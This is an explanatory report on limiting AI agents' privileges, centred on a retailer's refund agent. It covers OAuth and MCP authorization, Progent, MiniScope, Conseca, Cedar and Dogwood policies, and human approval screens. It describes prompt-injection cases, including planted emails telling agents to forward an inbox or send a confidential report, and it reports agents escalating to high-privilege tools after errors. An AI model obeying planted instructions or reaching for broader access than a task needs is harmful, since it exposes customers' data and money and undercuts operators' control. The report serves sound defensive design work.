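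Parkinson and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on eight models. They added a privilege label and a cost rating from 1 to 10 to each tool's description, and separately tested an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, whose safe completion rate rose more than any other model's when the descriptions and the instruction were combined.

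| Information given | Chose high privilege too early | Used high privilege at any point | Completed the task without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Privilege labels alone mostly delayed the agent's use of the powerful tool. The agent tried all three standard tools, got an error from each, and then escalated, although retrying any of them would have worked. Labels in the same format that gave response times instead of privilege did not reduce early escalation in any of the eight models, so the content of the label matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of tasks, because it usually stopped and reported the errors.

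Newer models have replaced most of these models, and real tools are rarely interchangeable, so the percentages will not apply to the refund agent, but errors will probably have a similar effect on it. If an order lookup times out, the agent may use the database query tool instead, which can reach every customer's orders. The retailer can have the lookup tool retry automatically, so that a brief fault never reaches the model. It can also replace the general query tool with narrower ones.

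### Whose credentials the agent uses

The credential sent with each request determines what an agent may do in other services. Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent one fixed set of credentials for every task, covering everything its role might need.

An agent that uses an employee's account can do whatever the employee can, and the service's log shows only the employee's name. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and a narrow role may read or change data beyond what the organisation intended. The refund agent should have its own account for payments. For order lookups, the gateway can also pass on the logged-in customer's identity, so the order service can refuse requests for anyone else's orders.

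Many services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's behalf without the user's password. The user signs in on the service's own page and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The service then issues an access token that carries those scopes, and the program sends the token with each request.

Scopes are often too broad for an agent's task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, without limiting the recipient or the amount. Apps can also request more access than they use. According to *OAuthHub* (2026), the scheduling service Doodle requests permission to see and download any of a user's Google calendars, though it displays only blocks of free time.

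An operator can limit the damage by keeping the real token away from the agent. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediary that stores the user's credentials and gives the agent only a session token. When the agent makes a call, the intermediary checks the session's permissions, substitutes the real credential and forwards the request. Someone who steals the session token can do only what the intermediary allows, and only until the session ends. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design called SUDP, in which the user approves one exact operation and the holder of the credentials carries it out itself.

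Sub-agents need less access than the agent that calls them. Some access tokens let the holder add restrictions but not remove them, so an agent can pass a sub-agent a more restricted copy. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. Its program sets the maximum access for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool output, and each sub-agent's access must stay within that limit.

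### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Operators who connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) cannot assume that every server checks credentials, because a draft of the specification from before the July 2026 release makes authorization optional. The draft's OAuth rules apply to servers that agents reach over HTTP. A local server, which exchanges text directly with the agent program on the same machine, should instead take its credentials from the machine's environment. The sandbox then has to prevent the agent's shell commands from reading those credentials.

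For protected remote servers, the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the service that issues tokens to implement OAuth 2.1. Sage IT's *What OAuth model does MCP use*, a consultancy's summary of the same July revision, lists further requirements:

- The agent program must use PKCE, which proves that the program collecting a token is the one that started the login.
- Each server must check that the token was issued for that server, so a token for the email server does not work at the payment server.
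- The agent program must check which service issued the login response.

The revision also changes how an agent program identifies itself to a service it has never used. It recommends a published metadata document and keeps the older method, automatic registration, only for compatibility.

Scopes can grow during a task. The protocol recommends that a client start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that, under the July revision, each new request should include the scopes the client requested earlier. This prevents a long task from losing access halfway through, but access tends to accumulate. The revision also clarifies how clients obtain refresh tokens, which they exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. A stolen refresh token removes much of the benefit of short expiry times, so the intermediary should hold these tokens.

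These rules determine who is connecting, to which server and with which scopes. Unless the server's designers create unusually fine scopes, a token that permits refunds permits a $5,000 refund as well as a $5 one, so the retailer still needs its value checks.

### Progent

A policy that covers every task an agent might receive is broader than any single task requires. Progent, MiniScope and Conseca each derive a smaller set of permissions for the current task.

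Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write rules about tool names and arguments from the user's request. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules and refuses whatever no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy. A solver, which is a program that determines whether logical conditions can ever hold, compares the old policy P with the proposal P′. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically when:

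A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any proposal that would allow even one new call needs approval.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. Reading mail and posting to Slack are new permissions, so adding them to the policy requires approval. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to that name, which doesn't require approval. One of the emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. Sending email would be another new permission, so the approver can still refuse it even if the instructions lead the model that writes the policy to add it.

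The team tested Progent on two prompt injection benchmarks, with GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks. A defence that chose a set of tools for each task but ignored the arguments passed to them did worse on AgentDojo, both at stopping attacks and at preserving useful work.

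Both headline figures come from runs that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so they measure how well the model wrote policies rather than how well the approval step works. On AgentDojo, a fixed initial policy with no updates reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, and human review of the initial policy and every expansion reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewers had few to consider. Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product.

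### MiniScope

MiniScope works with the OAuth scopes that services already offer. The agent first submits a plan, which lists the calls it expects to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan:

minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s)

Here x(s) is 1 if the set includes scope s and 0 otherwise, and each planned call needs at least one included scope that covers it. A scope's weight is the number of different calls it permits. Choosing the smallest scope for each call separately does not always give the lowest total weight. Suppose two calls each have a separate scope that permits three operations, while a third scope covers both calls and permits five operations. The separate scopes have a total weight of six, so the shared scope, with a weight of five, is better. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can each be authorised by more than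 one scope.

If the plan needs scopes that the user has not yet granted, MiniScope displays a permission prompt. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests triggered a permission prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. The calculation and checks added 1% to 6% to the running time. When language models chose the scopes instead, commercial models matched MiniScope's answer in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. Many of the answers that didn't match granted too much access. For this comparison, the researchers treated MiniScope's own definition of "smallest" as correct. They did not measure how many attacks succeeded.

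The same calculation found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their listed actions needed. At the time of the study, ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading mail, for which scopes covering 32 operations would have been enough. It requested scopes covering 50, including changing and deleting mail.

A task can have more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its optimum is unique. At the retailer, the agent could check a delivery with access to all of one customer's orders or to all of today's orders. Each grant includes records that the other does not, and counting operations does not show which exposure is worse, so someone at the retailer has to decide. MiniScope's scopes also do not restrict arguments, so once a session permits sending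 mail, planted text can change the recipient.

### Conseca

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that keeps untrusted text away from the language model that writes the agent's policy. The model receives only the user's request and context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the current user's name, the email addresses on the system and the names of folders. It writes the policy before the agent reads any messages, and ordinary code enforces the policy.

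For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy allowed mail only from the current user, only to company addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it banned deletion. For a request to organise files, a policy might let the agent remove files only from the temporary folder. Each rule comes with a written reason, which a person can review and the agent receives when the program refuses a call.

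The prototype ran 20 email and file tasks five times each, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column is based on a single planted email with instructions to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails. The test is small and the model old, but the result illustrates the main trade-off. A policy writer without access to the emails cannot be manipulated by them, but it also cannot predict which actions a legitimate email will require.

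### When the request comes from a stranger

Progent, MiniScope and Conseca all treat the person making the request as trusted. That suits an assistant working for its owner, but the refund agent takes requests from the public. If a model wrote the policy from a customer's message, a customer who asked for a $400 refund to a new card could get a policy that allowed it.

Mellafe Zuvic goes further, arguing that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, even indirectly, because planted text that corrupts a call can also corrupt any limit the model helps set. Progent addresses this risk by combining the model's rules with fixed rules written by a person. The fixed rules apply first, and a call goes to the model's rules only if the fixed ones neither allow nor forbid it. To set a ceiling, the retailer therefore has to forbid refunds above $500 explicitly. If it instead writes a fixed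 rule that allows refunds up to $500, the model's rules can no longer narrow that permission for a particular task.

Noyan proposes an arrangement that suits the retailer better, combining a maximum set of permissions for each role, a classifier that identifies the kind of task, and a list of forbidden combinations of permissions. The retailer could write one small policy for delivery questions, which allows only order lookup, and another for damaged goods, which adds refunds up to the price of the order. The order number comes from the customer's logged-in account, not from the message. The classifier still reads the message, so a customer can mislead it, but can gain no more than the wider of the two policies allows. The arrangement fails when a customer asks about a late parcel and then reports, in the same conversation, that it has arrived broken, because the agent has no refund tool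 until the program classifies the conversation again.

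## Writing rules that can be checked before use

Once the retailer decides on its limits, someone has to write them in a format that a program can apply. Formats differ in which limits they can express and in how much the retailer can check about a rule before applying it to real refunds.

### Five forms of one rule

The table shows the rule "ask a supervisor before refunding more than $100", or the nearest equivalent, in five common forms.

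| Form | The refund rule | What it can express | What a program can establish before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command prefix | `ask: refund issue` | The first words of a shell command | Which prefixes overlap |
| Allow, ask or deny entry | `ask: issue_refund` | A tool and, in some products, simple patterns in its arguments | Which entries overlap or never apply |
| Statement in a policy language | `permit issue_refund when amount <= 100` | Conditions on the caller, the tool and its arguments | Whether any possible request breaks a limit |
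| Rule with memory | `forbid issue_refund when amount > 100 unless approved` | The same, plus earlier calls, counts and totals | Less, depending on the language |
| Plain English | "Ask a supervisor before refunding more than $100" | Anything | Nothing for certain |

Codex's rules for shell commands match command prefixes. A prefix can distinguish `refund issue` from `refund list`, but it can't compare an amount with $100, so the retailer would have to hold every refund or none. A prefix rule also misses any other command with the same effect. An entry that names the tool avoids this problem, but it usually can't compare amounts either.

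Plain English can express any rule, but the model may not follow it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites a count of 2,853 open-source projects, 90.6% of which had a file of written instructions for coding agents. It also cites evaluations in which agents complied with individual instructions only 79.75% to 85.64% of the time. An operator can measure this compliance rate but can't prove that the next refund will follow the rule. The same applies when a separate reviewing model reads the instructions.

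Cedar can compare numbers, but it has only two verdicts, "permit" and "forbid". To express "ask", the retailer needs a rule with memory. Dogwood, which AWS released in 2026, extends Cedar with conditions on what the agent has already done. Slightly simplified, the refund policy in Dogwood might read:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };

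forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 100 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m Action::"request_approval"::response {
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order: context.input.order,
    output.approved: true } };
```

The first rule permits refunds of up to $500. The second refuses refunds above $100 unless a supervisor has approved a refund on the same order in the last 30 minutes. A $180 refund fails until the agent calls the approval tool and the supervisor agrees. A $600 refund matches no permit rule, so the program refuses it even with approval.

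### When rules conflict

A policy needs a scheme for deciding calls that match several rules or none. The refund agent's policy uses default deny for calls that match none and, like Codex, "strictest wins" for calls that match several. Other systems settle conflicts differently:

- Under "forbid wins", a single matching forbid rule is enough to refuse a call. Cedar combines this with default deny, so, as AWS explains, it allows a call only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does.
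- Under "first match", the program reads the list from the top and applies the first rule that fits. Many network firewalls work this way.

Suppose the retailer has two rules, "allow refunds of up to $100" and "deny refunds on orders more than 90 days old". A customer's request for a $60 refund on a 120-day-old order matches both.

| Scheme | Outcome |
|---|---|
| First match, with the allow rule listed first | Allowed |
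| First match, with the deny rule listed first | Refused |
| Forbid wins | Refused |
| Strictest wins | Refused |

"First match" makes exceptions easy, because the operator can put a narrow rule above a broad one. But someone who inserts a line in the wrong place can change the effect of every line below it. Under "forbid wins", the order does not matter, and anyone who reads a forbid rule knows that no other rule can override it. But exceptions have to be written inside the forbid rule.

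AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application in which one rule lets users view their own photos and anyone's public image files. To make the rule easier to read, a developer splits it into three, which permit owners, permit image files and forbid access to private files. The new version looks equivalent, but the forbid rule overrides the permit rules, so owners can no longer view their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into an "unless" clause on the image-file rule restores the original behaviour.

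### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, presented what they believed was the first framework for enforcing customisable safety rules on LLM agents as they run. Each rule has a trigger, a list of checks and a response. The refund rule would look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check amount_above_100
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent issues a refund, the program runs the check and, if the result is true, asks a person. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model reconsider its plan.

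The team tested hand-written rules in three settings. The rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and brought a simulated self-driving car into compliance in eight scenarios where it had previously failed. Without the rules, a household robot agent carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With them, it carried out none, though its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the code agent's rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so that result shows that the language can express known dangers, but not that its rules catch unforeseen ones.

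AgentSpec is flexible because `amount_above_100` is a Python function, which can perform any calculation. For the same reason, no program can determine in general what such a function will do with every input. AWS gives this as a reason for using Cedar, which has no loops or stored state. Those restrictions make it possible to check a Cedar policy against every request its tools could receive.

### Cedar Analysis step by step

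AWS checks a Cedar policy in four steps.

1. A generator reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, which lists each tool, its arguments and their types. A validator compares the rules with the schema. It rejects a rule that refers to `refund_total` if the tool's argument is called `amount`, or one that compares text with a number.
2. A compiler translates each rule into a logical formula about an unknown request, r. If P₁ to Pₙ are the permit rules and F₁ to Fₘ the forbid rules, the whole policy becomes:

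   Allow(r) = (P₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Pₙ(r)) ∧ ¬(F₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Fₘ(r))

3. A solver searches for any request that makes Allow(r) true. If none exists, the policy refuses everything.
4. The solver then searches for a request that makes Allow(r) false. If none exists, the policy allows everything.

AWS runs the last two checks on each tool separately, because a policy can restrict refunds correctly but allow every discount. One of its examples permits refunds only for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum. This rule can never apply, because its writer used "and" instead of "or". Another example permits a bulk discount if the order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order.

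The analysis also finds rules that have no effect because another rule overrides them. In a third example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Each rule is reasonable alone, but the second blocks every refund the first permits. AWS checks the full set of rules when an operator attaches it to a gateway, and rejects the change if it finds such an error.

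These results are only as reliable as the translation into formulas. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes computer-checked proofs that the translation is correct, along with five analyses that AWS uses. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in the translating compiler during development. If the solver works correctly, the proofs guarantee that an analysis never approves a policy that breaks the property being tested and never raises a false alarm. The analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications. The compiler took less than 20 milliseconds to generate each query and the solver took less than 40 to answer it, so a team can run the analyses after every edit.

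### An added condition that permits more

The same method can compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a rule permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. Someone then edits the exception so that it applies only to such orders with more than 200 items. The new rule permits the discount on more orders, although the added condition makes it look stricter.

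Let q be the number of items and L mean that the order includes limited-edition products.

Old(q, L) = q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L

New(q, L) = q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

The solver looks for requests that only one version allows. No request satisfies Old but not New. Requests that satisfy New but not Old are those where:

L ∧ 50 ≤ q ≤ 200

The added condition narrowed the exception, so the edited rule permits discounts on limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, which the old rule prohibited. For example, an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

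A few test cases could easily miss this difference. Both versions give the same verdict on an order of 30 items, one of 250 limited-edition items and one of 73 ordinary items. Cedar Analysis reports the discount rule as "more permissive" and the untouched refund rule as "equivalent". Its other possible results are "less permissive" and "incomparable", which means that each version allows something the other refuses. Progent uses a similar comparison to decide which policy changes need approval. The solver can't determine whether the retailer wanted to offer the extra discounts.

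### Rules with memory

Dogwood can express limits that Cedar can't, but it has drawbacks. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's automated analysis does not support conditions on past events, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The gateway also has to keep a reliable record of events, and checking a rule can take longer as that record grows.

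The retailer can still prove that its refund policy never allows more than $500. The permit rule is plain Cedar, so a Cedar proof can establish this limit for that rule alone. Only the forbid rule uses memory, and since a forbid rule can only take permissions away, the proof also holds for the combined policy. This would not work if a permit rule used memory.

Rule writers have to be careful about which events a rule counts. Dogwood distinguishes between a request and the response that the gateway records when the tool succeeds. InfoQ describes a $5,000 cap on transfers and an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up responses lets all three pass because the total is still zero when it checks them, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third.

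A rule that checks for earlier requests can also go wrong by matching the request it is evaluating. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that blocks a second transfer within a minute of the first. The rule must check for a completed transfer because the history already includes the current request. If it checked for requests instead, it would block every transfer.

The approval rule in the refund policy has a similar weakness. An approval lasts for 30 minutes, so the agent could use it for two $180 refunds on the same order. An AWS pattern for one-time approvals permits a transfer only if no other has completed since the latest approval. But two simultaneous requests could both pass, so the retailer still needs the payment service's cap on refunds per order.

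AWS's *Temporal policies* lists further limits. A policy engine can hold up to 25 rules with memory, each with up to three operators that refer to the past and a window of no more than 24 hours. The caller supplies the session ID that determines which history a rule reads, so the retailer's own program, not the model, has to set it. If an administrator adds or changes a rule with memory, AWS ends the open sessions because their histories no longer match the rules.

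### Agenra

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that some properties of rules with memory can be proved. Agenra is a policy language whose enforcement program is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about code. It focuses on permissions that calls use up, such as the right to send one email.

Agenra counts each call against the first permission in the list that matches it and has some quota left, so widening a permission can break a legitimate task. The paper's example involves deleting two files, but refunds work in the same way. Suppose the agent may issue one store credit and one card refund per complaint, with the permissions listed in that order. It can refund the card and then add the credit. If a manager widens the first permission to cover either kind of refund, the card refund uses up that permission. The credit is then refused because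 the second permission covers only card refunds. The agent can also refund the card twice, which the old rules prevented. Testing each call on its own would reveal neither problem.

The difficulty remains even with a cleverer way of choosing permissions. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, the program has to count a request for A against one of them without knowing whether B or C comes next, so either choice can block the next call.

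Agenra therefore checks whether a change preserves existing work:

sequences the old rules allow ⊆ sequences the new rules allow

Agenra looks for a relationship between the old and new usage counters that remains true after every possible call. If it finds one, every old sequence of calls still works, whatever its length. The researchers wrote 51 policy changes to test this. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the existing sequences and none of the 30 that broke one. It also certified a real change, in which the makers of the Dyad app builder raised a free-message quota from five to ten. The 51 changes are not a representative sample, so it is unclear how often the method would succeed on ordinary edits.

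A change can preserve old tasks and still be unsafe. In the paper's main example, an agent may send a report once. Raising that quota to two keeps every old sequence but allows a second send. Agenra looks for forbidden sequences by trying every possibility up to a fixed length. This took 0.8 seconds for six events and 154 seconds for eight, so it is practical only for short tasks. The proofs also assume that the program handles one call at a time.

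The trials with live agents provide weaker evidence. Planted instructions made an unguarded Qwen model send a confidential report in 15 of 20 attempts. Agenra stopped all of them, but so did a simple guard that the researchers wrote by hand. The first version of the policy also lacked a rule about where the message text came from, so it would have allowed five improper calls even though the proofs were correct.

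### Who should write the rules

Research papers and production systems differ in who writes the rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that end users write free-form rules in four policy layers of production systems and one plugin, but in none of the 13 research papers it examined. In four of the papers, a model drafted the policy for a person to review, which none of the production layers did.

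*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well ordinary users write rules. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

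| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval prompts per person | Prompts for unrequested actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Participants who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, although only the difference from the first group remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Setting rules also did not reliably save time over the session.

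The broad categories explain part of this. A single rule for "spending money" had to cover both the airport ride the user wanted and a lounge pass nobody had requested. But every private-data action in the simulation was unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything the user had asked for. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They did not know which actions were coming, and they had no real money or data at stake. The study can't show why this group approved more often, but it does show that the strictness of an "ask" rule depends on the person who answers.

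The retailer's finance manager is better placed than these participants because past refunds and losses are on record. The manager can use these records to choose firm limits and keep "ask" for cases that need judgement, but few finance managers can write Cedar.

### Translating English into rules

A language model can translate plain-English rules into a policy language. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that does this for Cedar, and AWS later extended it to Dogwood. Ordinary code enforces the resulting policy, so the model can introduce mistakes only while someone is writing it.

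AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how a model turns a natural-language document into policy rules. The model splits the document into single rules, sets aside those that the policy language can't express, and translates the rest using the schema of the agent's tools. A compiler then checks that each rule is well formed and uses only names that exist. If a rule fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. For Cedar rules, AWS also checks for policies that allow everything or nothing.

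The model sets aside some rules, such as one telling agents to use sound professional judgement, because they describe no particular action. Others require something a policy engine can't do. For example, it can refuse a message that contains an identity number but can't remove the number. Dogwood also can't recognise weekends or public holidays.

AWS reports that the checks significantly improve translation accuracy but gives no figures. Wang and colleagues measured rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model that is old by current standards. The rules caught 87% of risky code. For the household robot, about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. Yan measured a related task, in which a model sorted tools into categories from their descriptions so that a plain-language rule could apply to them. A "never" rule based on the model's labels failed to stop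 14% of the tools it should have covered.

The checks can't establish whether a valid rule matches the author's intention, and English often leaves the intention unclear.

| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "No more than three refunds an hour" | Whether the limit applies to each order, each customer or the whole agent |
| "Refunds may not total more than $1,000" | Whether failed attempts count, and over what period |
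| "A recently approved refund" | How long an approval lasts |
| "Refunds of up to $500" | Whether the tool measures amounts in dollars or cents |

The last of these could cause trouble for the retailer. If the refund tool takes amounts in cents, a rule that permits `amount <= 500` caps refunds at $5. The rule is well formed, refers to a real argument, and allows some requests but not all, so it passes every check. AWS returns each rule next to the sentence it came from and asks a person to compare them. The finance manager may not know which unit the tool uses, and the engineer who does may not know the intended limit, so they should review the rule together.

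## Deciding which actions wait for a person

When a rule returns "ask", the retailer has to have a person decide. It chooses which refunds a supervisor sees, what appears on the supervisor's screen and what happens if nobody answers. It also has to make sure the program later pays exactly the refund the supervisor approved.

### How a tool call waits

Suppose the agent requests the $180 refund for the broken coffee machine at 11 p.m., and the supervisor starts work at 8 a.m.

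1. The program matches the call to an "ask" rule and stops the loop before the refund tool runs.
2. It saves the conversation, the waiting call with all its arguments, and an identifier for the request. The agent's process can then shut down for the night.
3. It puts the request in a queue that only authorised reviewers can open.
4. If the supervisor approves, the program reloads the saved state, checks that the approval still applies and runs the tool. If the supervisor refuses, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result. If nobody answers in time, the program refuses the call itself.

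Common frameworks differ in what they check when the run resumes. Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined specific versions of three in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. LangChain's approval component matches decisions to waiting calls by their position in a list, and OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval policy or any outside facts when the tool runs. The OpenAI Agents SDK looks up a decision tied to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. A retailer that builds on LangChain or OpenHands therefore has to add its own check before the payment.

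The main settings for the refund agent might look like this:

| Setting | Choice for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Which actions wait | Refunds above $100 and all database queries |
| Who decides | A supervisor for refunds, a database administrator for queries |
| What the reviewer sees | The amount, card, order, customer's message and earlier refunds on the order |
| How long a request stays open | 24 hours |
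| How long an approval lasts | 30 minutes, for one refund |
| What silence means | Refusal, and a message to the customer that a person will reply |

A request can stay open much longer than an approval lasts. A customer's complaint will still be valid in the morning, but the facts behind the supervisor's decision on the order may be out of date by then.

An unanswered request must count as refused, because otherwise an agent could get any action through by asking when nobody is on duty. The system that Jing tested refuses unanswered requests after a fixed time and logs the refusal without attributing it to any individual. Jing also cites a warning that agents can defeat separation of duties by approving one another's requests. The approval service should therefore verify that a person with the right role answered, and the agent should have no credential that lets it answer for them.

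### Reversibility, size and reach

The severity scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) runs from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10. Anthropic used the scale to grade harm after the fact, but an operator can apply the same criteria before a tool call runs: whether anyone can undo it, how much is at stake, and how many people or systems it affects.

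Small actions that the retailer can undo should go ahead. An action that is hard to undo should wait for a person once it is large enough to matter, and the policy should block it outright if it also affects many customers.

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Size | Reach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 of store credit | Yes, until the customer spends it | Small | One customer | allow |
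| $40 card refund | Rarely | Small | One customer | allow |
| $180 card refund | Rarely | Moderate | One customer | ask |
| Email to everyone who bought a product | No | Large | Thousands of customers | deny |

A rough calculation can help to set the threshold. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, c the probability that the reviewer catches a wrong one, L the loss that the retailer could not recover, and k the cost of one review. Asking is worthwhile when:

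p × c × L > k

If 2% of proposed refunds are wrong, supervisors catch half of those, and two minutes of a supervisor's time costs $1, asking a supervisor pays for itself once the loss from a wrong refund exceeds $100. A store credit can be larger than a card refund before asking is worthwhile, because the retailer can cancel some of the credit it issues by mistake.

The formula works for frequent actions with a known error rate. Nobody can estimate p for a disaster that has never happened, so a firm limit is better in that case. The formula also treats c as fixed, although reviewers catch less as the number of requests grows.

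### What the reviewer sees

Some approval screens display a summary that the agent wrote, which may be mistaken or, after a prompt injection, deliberately misleading. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes that trusted code outside the agent describe the action from the actual call. The agent must have no way to write on that screen or answer the approval request. If the trusted code cannot interpret an action, it should tell the reviewer so instead of presenting the action as safe.

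That last requirement causes frequent interruptions when an agent runs shell commands. Weng's prototype let 10.0% of 1,330 documented misuses of ordinary Unix programs pass without a prompt. On 28,798 examples of everyday commands, it marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect, so each of those would have interrupted the user. Trusting more programs reduces the interruptions but lets more misuse through. The refund agent largely avoids this problem because its calls have named fields for the order, the amount and the card.

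Course slides from UT Austin recommend showing the reviewer an action's targets, values, timing, content and preconditions. In their example, a request to publish a make-up quiz shows which student will get it, when it opens and closes, a fingerprint of the questions, and the condition that nobody has attempted it yet. A reviewer who saw only "publish the quiz?" would be leaving all these details to the agent.

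An approval request may describe a tool call exactly and still omit the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look right, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the file to an earlier step and to the user's instruction.

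Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
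| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of reorganising it is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with each screen.

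Participants took at least twice as long with the fuller screens as with the short description, and they reported a much heavier workload. A supervisor can spend 35 seconds on each of 20 refunds a day, but a developer cannot spend that long on each of hundreds of commands. For the $180 refund, the supervisor should see the facts listed in the settings and one sentence on the combined effect, such as "this would bring total refunds on a $180 order to $270". Ordinary code can produce that sentence from the payment service's records, without using the model.

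### Matching the approval to what runs

The program must execute what the reviewer saw. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, for the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the general agent OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product executed. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on changed. An approval should therefore cover a command with all its arguments, the folder and machine where it runs, and the contents of any script it starts.

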